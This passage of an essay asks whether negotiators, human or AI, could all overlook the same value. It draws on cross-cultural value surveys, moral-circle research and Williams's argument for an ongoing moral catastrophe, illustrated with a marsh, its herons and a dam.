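But breadth can also leave every concern too weak to protect anything. Suppose one person in ten values a unit of water in the marsh as much as a unit in the taps, and everyone else is indifferent to the marsh. A model that matched the average would give marsh water a tenth of the weight of tap water. The town's concern for the marsh was just as weak and failed to save it, and ten such models would do no better. Ten people chosen at random would have a 65% chance of including at least one who values the marsh, and that person, if given a veto, could block a deal that drains it.

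Huang and colleagues found that the models' average profile across ten broad values correlated at 0.99 with the average human profile, although individual people differed greatly. Those values are too coarse for conclusions about marshes, but the result fits this worry because it suggests that a group of models can resemble the human average while losing much of the variety among people.

Different instructions might restore some of that variety. One model could speak for the farmers, another for the fishing families and a third for the herons, and the travel experiment suggests that a short description of an employer's values can change what a model protects. But someone first has to think of including the herons, and the farmers and the town have to let the herons' representative refuse the dam.

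## What human groups overlook in common

People decide which AI systems take part in a bargain and what those systems argue for, so whether the herons are protected depends largely on what people care about. People differ from one another more than AI models seem to, which should make it rarer for all of them to overlook the same thing. But people share a biology, and every society has to raise children and settle quarrels, so there could still be some things that everyone overlooks.

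### Values that recur across cultures

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed the model of human values that researchers now use most. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) tested its latest questionnaire on 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. Each of the 57 items describes what a person finds important, and respondents rate how similar that person is to them. Three items measure each of 19 values.

The table shows some of the results. Scores are relative to each respondent's own average, so a negative score means that a value matters less than the average value does, not that people are indifferent to it.

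| Value | Rank among 19 | Median score of the 49 groups |
|---|---|---|
| Caring for members of one's own group | 1 | 0.79 |
| Equality, justice and protection for all people | 5 | 0.50 |
| Accepting people who are different | 6 | 0.37 |
| Preserving the natural environment | 12 | −0.11 |
| Tradition | 17 | −0.72 |
| Power over people | 19 | −1.40 |

Nature is a middling concern in most places, with scores between −0.24 and 0.09 in the middle half of the groups. Most of the researchers recruited whoever was convenient, and Schwartz and Cieciuch warn against comparing one group's average with another's. The 19 values themselves are well supported, however. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, distinguished all 19 among 9,590 people in China.

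Anthropologists' field reports cover many societies that questionnaires rarely reach. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, used such reports on 60 societies to test their theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. The theory predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources, and respecting property.

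The researchers read 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms and found 962 moral judgments of these behaviours, of which 961 were positive. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who could admire open theft as a show of dominance. Respect for property appeared in 90% of the societies, helping kin in 78% and dividing disputed resources in only 15%. Societies also seemed to rank the values differently, with some putting family before the wider group and others doing the reverse.

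In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) extended the search to 256 societies by having a computer count words associated with each value. They again found most of the seven values in most societies, but the method was crude. For example, human readers had found family values in 138 paragraphs from the original 60 societies, while a model that used the word counts flagged 579 paragraphs, including 110 of those 138.

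People's judgments about particular dilemmas also show both agreement and variation. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected 70,000 responses to three dilemmas about sacrificing one life to save several. The general pattern of preferences was the same in every country, but the preferences were much stronger in some countries than in others.

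### Why a list of shared values cannot show what is missing

Researchers can only count the values they think to look for. Schwartz's 19 definitions cover the welfare of all people and the natural environment, but none names animals, people not yet born or machines. Curry and colleagues looked for seven values. The word lists for the larger study began with suggestions from its three authors and five colleagues who already knew the theory. If some society considered it a serious duty to keep a marsh wet, the researchers in either study would not have added an eighth value to their list.

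Anthropologists mostly write about what people praise, condemn or argue over, so their field reports are unlikely to mention something that nobody in a society cares about. But an omission doesn't prove indifference, because Curry and colleagues found more of the seven values in societies with more material to read (a correlation of 0.43). The low figure for dividing disputed resources also reflects a strict definition, which excluded general praise for sharing.

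*Morality through the lens of Confucian heritage countries* argues that Western and non-Western researchers in moral psychology both use existing theories to look for patterns that cultures share, and so pay too little attention to moral ideas specific to one place. A diverse group of negotiators would add those local ideas to a bargain, so studies that look for shared patterns may understate the range of things such a group values.

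A shared value can also conceal disagreement about whom it protects. Alfano and colleagues found a report that the Bedouin regarded stealing an enemy's cattle as "an exploit to be proud of". Two societies that both insist on respect for property may still make a deal that takes everything a third one owns.

If Curry and colleagues are right about what morality is for, all societies may share the same gap. In a reply to critics, they predict that people will consider harm morally neutral in purely competitive situations, where one side can gain only if the other loses. The herons and the farmers are in that situation because both need the same water and the herons have nothing to offer in return.

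The critics' examples suggest that moral concern extends further than this. In comments published with the study, the psychologist Paul Bloom points out that people care a lot about the treatment of the dead, and Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban mention India's norm against killing cows. Curry and colleagues reply that rules about corpses may protect public health. Even so, people clearly have moral rules about some beings that cannot make or keep an agreement.

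### How far moral concern reaches

Some researchers avoid part of the problem by surveying people directly about particular groups. *Future Generations Hold the Lowest Moral Standing* reports 15 studies in which people showed less moral concern for future generations than for present-day groups that already receive little, including human outgroups. The gap appeared whether participants could give concern freely or had to treat it as limited, so competition for concern doesn't explain it. It also appeared among participants who cared unusually strongly about the future. The paper attributes the gap to how remote future people seem.

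Concern also falls with distance in time. Across five studies with 1,652 participants, *Moral Future-Thinking* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2024) found that people felt more obligation towards those in the near future than those in the far future. The difference seemed larger for humans than for animals.

These findings show little concern, but they don't rule out some. Good Good Good's *New study* describes a 2026 survey in which Law and colleagues showed Americans a list of the present generation and the next 50, each lasting 25 years, and asked which belonged in their moral circle. According to the article's headline, Americans care more about future generations than people think. If politicians also underestimate how much their voters care, they could bargain away something those voters would have defended.

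Opinions about nature are more divided. *Cross-national insights into moral expansiveness* (2025) uses nationally representative surveys of 640,178 people to compare the moral worth they give to nature and to human outgroups. At least 25% of participants valued nature over humans, and about 35% did the reverse. An earlier version of the study, *Cross-Cultural Insights into Moral Expansiveness*, found no consistent evidence that valuing nature comes at the expense of valuing humans.

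Stated concern for strangers is somewhat related to what people will give up. In *Group Identity, Moral Expansiveness, and Generosity Across 69 Countries*, 51,404 adults did a task in which money for one recipient meant less for another. People with wider moral circles kept less for themselves and gave more to both national and international charities.

A common cause of neglect could be *moral parochialism*, the tendency to judge a wrong less severely if it happened far away or long ago, or if local authorities approved of it. Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015), in *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, studied the tendency in places ranging from cities to small-scale communities. *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm* later found roughly equal levels of it in Seoul and Los Angeles, although people in the two cities explained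 wrongdoing differently. This is some evidence that the tendency is universal. The effect of official approval is worrying for treaties, because a government's signature might make the harm that a treaty causes seem more acceptable.

People may acquire some kinds of neglect as they grow up. In *When development constricts our moral circle*, Marshall, Wilks and colleagues (2025) review research in which younger children had wider moral circles than older ones on several topics. Adults at a negotiation may therefore be indifferent to something most of them cared about as children.

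These surveys compare people, animals and nature, and provide little evidence about digital minds, which few people had a reason to ask about until recently. Companies could create such minds in large numbers before anyone knows how many people would give up anything for their sake.

### Faint concern is more common than none

Future people, animals, nature and distant strangers all have some defenders in these surveys, though most people's concern for them is probably weak. Weak concern can still leave a marsh nearly dry, as the calculations with small weights showed, but it gives campaigners something to build on.

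How negotiators are chosen also matters. Governments that each represent their average citizen, like AI models that match the average person, can lose minority views that a random group of people would probably include. The national characteristics examined in *Cross-national insights into moral expansiveness* explain only 5–7% of the variation in how much moral worth people assign, so most of the variation seems to lie within countries. Five ordinary citizens of one country might therefore cover more values than five ambassadors, although someone who states a preference on a questionnaire wouldn't necessarily block a dam over it.

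However, researchers could include all these groups in a survey only because the groups already had names. Any evidence for a dimension that nobody has thought of has to be indirect, because no survey can include it.

### Williams's case for an unnoticed catastrophe

The philosopher Evan Williams makes the best-known argument of this indirect kind in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015). Williams argues that liberal Western societies are probably doing something terribly wrong without knowing it. A wrong counts as a moral catastrophe only if it is serious, has a very large number of victims or is comparably bad, and involves many members of society.

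One of Williams's two arguments is an induction from history. Nearly every past society oppressed people for irrelevant reasons, fought needless wars or approved of torture, and many of those responsible believed they were doing right. The Romans thought themselves civilized because they had abolished human sacrifice, yet they crucified people and kept slaves. Williams's parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted. If present values are correct, his generation would be the first to find them obvious, and he thinks it naive to assume such a coincidence.

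His other argument counts the ways to go wrong. A society can be mistaken about who matters morally, what harms them, how to weigh their interests against one another, or what it owes to people in the future. Many of these mistakes can go in either direction. A country may punish criminals too harshly or too leniently, for example, and fight too many foreign wars or too few. Suppose we are 95% confident that we are not making a catastrophic mistake on each of 15 independent issues. The chance that we are right about all of them is

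0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46

so it is more likely than not that we are wrong about at least one.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the mistakes are independent. If the 15 mistakes always occurred together, perhaps because one false belief caused them all, the chance of making none would be 95%, and if no two could occur together, it would be 25%. Williams points out that some of them exclude each other, since the same punishment cannot be both too harsh and too lenient. He also thinks a full list would be much longer than 15. With 30 independent issues, the chance of being right about all of them falls to 21%.

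Some philosophers would reject the argument because they think there are no moral facts for a society to get wrong. Williams replies that a sincere Nazi was still living a morally disastrous life, and he addresses the rest of the paper to people who agree. Readers who disagree can still ask whether a policy harms outsiders, or whether its supporters would regret it on reflection. Other philosophers think morality excuses people who could not have known better, which may reduce their blame but not the harm to their victims.

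The induction could also stop working, since some generation might be the first to get everything right. Williams answers that the parents of such a generation would probably have been nearly right, and our parents were not. This is plausible, though he notes that he is not a historian and that his claim about how sincere past wrongdoers were is mostly an impression.

He does not think a society can protect itself by taking precautions against each possible mistake, because precautions use up resources and avoiding one mistake can mean making the opposite one. He recommends faster moral and scientific progress, along with laws that are easy to change, such as laws that expire unless legislators renew them. The valley could adopt a water treaty that expires in the same way, but the renewal date would have to come before the marsh was damaged beyond recovery.

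### Most past wrongs had critics

A society can do something terrible while many people in it object. *Universal indifference*, where nobody anywhere values a dimension, is therefore different from *lack of representation*, where somebody values it but no party to the bargain does. The bargain may sacrifice the dimension in both cases because the parties ignore it, but with a lack of representation, somebody already knows what is wrong.

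American slavery was a clear case of people lacking representation. Enslaved people knew what was being done to them, and many escaped or rebelled. They also had free allies. Williams quotes the writer Henry David Thoreau, who argued in 1849 that a just man's proper place under an unjust government was prison. By 1861, opposition to slavery was strong enough that southern states were leaving the Union because they feared abolition.

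Congress responded by passing the Corwin Amendment, which would have permanently denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery. It never took effect, but Williams thinks it might have prevented the Civil War. It was an attempted compromise between free and slave states, and the enslaved people whose freedom would have been given up had no vote.

Most of Williams's other historical examples are similar. The people whom inquisitors tortured and conquistadors killed strongly objected to it. His induction is therefore good evidence that powerful groups disregard those without power, but much weaker evidence that all of humanity overlooks the same thing. The treaty cases support this reading, since people were already fishing the Colorado delta when the commissioners divided the river.

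The second argument has the same limitation. Williams takes his examples from public debates about abortion, prisons, poverty and farm animals, and all of these issues have active campaigners. *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, an online essay that restates his argument under the same title, begins with its author's belief that factory farming is already such a catastrophe. Of the possibilities Williams describes, only a mistake about an issue that nobody has raised would be a blind spot for everyone. We can't infer from the 46% figure how likely such a mistake is.

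He does offer one example that he expects readers never to have considered. A thick bundle of nerve fibres connects the two halves of the human brain. Suppose it lets a dominant mind in one half give orders to a subordinate mind in the other, rather than joining the halves into one mind. The United States would then contain 300 million slaves whom nobody had ever tried to help. The example is far-fetched. It is also not entirely new, because philosophers have discussed the idea of two minds in one body since at least 1971. Any example of an unnoticed wrong has this second weakness, because somebody must have noticed the wrong to give the example.

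The subordinate minds would presumably object to their situation if they could, and herons have an interest in not starving. In that sense, when any being that can suffer is harmed, the problem is that it has no representation in the bargaining. The only things that every being could be indifferent to are things that do not feel, such as carvings on a cliff, and kinds of value that nobody has yet imagined.

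This also means that looking for past critics is a biased test. Historians can find critics of slavery because its victims could speak and some of them could write. Animals and people not yet born leave no such record, and digital minds might not either if their makers train them not to complain. Any list of past wrongs also contains only those that somebody eventually recognized. The history of dissent shows that many apparent blind spots were failures of representation, but it cannot show that all of them were.

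### When similar values lead to different extremes

The surveys measure what people value in familiar circumstances. Very powerful technology could let them pursue those values much further, and people who agree now might then want quite different things.

The writer Scott Alexander, whom Carlsmith quotes at length, compares moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. All the lines share a route between Balboa Park and West Oakland, so a passenger there can take any of them. Further on, one goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs, on the opposite side of the map. Similarly, nearly all moral systems approve of charity and condemn stealing from the poor, but they diverge in extreme cases. Alexander jokes that utilitarianism would fill the universe with rats on heroin, while religious morality would have everyone singing hymns inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

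Carlsmith gives a more realistic example. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. Both might pay for the same hospital. But if either group controlled the universe, classical utilitarians would fill it with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. Carlsmith sees no obvious force that would bring people's values back together. People with false beliefs about the world keep running into contrary evidence, but values don't get corrected this way. He still thinks many people would create a far better future than a paperclip maximizer would.

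Scarcity can turn differences in values into conflict. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes would satisfy both until there wasn't enough energy to finish both projects.

How far human values would diverge is uncertain. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* gives the example of a utilitarian and a Christian who both work to reduce poverty today but might each find the other's ideal future a terrible loss. It also notes the main objection, that people might largely agree about good outcomes after enough reflection.

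Greater differences between the parties' aims could leave fewer things unprotected, because they make it more likely that one party will defend something the others would trade away. Suppose some parties would profit from creating digital servants with bad lives. A classical utilitarian might accept this in return for enough happiness elsewhere, but a negative utilitarian with a veto would have a strong reason to refuse.

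But people may also come to value fewer things as they make their values more systematic. Someone might oppose draining the marsh because they pity the herons, enjoy the view and dislike waste, and then adopt a theory in which only one of those reasons counts. Suppose three people all value the same 8 of a valley's 12 features. If each adopts a theory that keeps a different 2 of those 8, the group values only 6. The total can rise above 8 only if the theories also lead people to value features that none of them valued before. If each person also came to value a different one of the other 4 features, the group would value 9.

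Even when the parties' values cover more features of the world, they may still leave out a given one. Neither kind of utilitarian has a reason to preserve the carvings for their own sake, and the person who wants everything red would paint them. Agreement after reflection would not guarantee the carvings' safety either, because if everyone arrived at the same values and those values left out the carvings, no party with unusual values would remain to object.

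Grace doubts that small differences in values usually do so much damage. The standard examples remove a value completely, such as the dislike of boredom. Grace compares this to drawing a face without a nose, a mistake that a child drawing from memory might make but that an AI system trained on many pictures of faces almost never makes. Grace therefore expects AI systems that learn human values from plenty of examples to get them roughly right.

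Negotiators write rights and quotas into a treaty one at a time, so they can leave out something they care about. Such an omission is easier to repair than indifference, because a party that valued the missing item would want to reopen the deal once it noticed the damage. No party to the Colorado River Compact valued the delta, so none had that reason to send water there.
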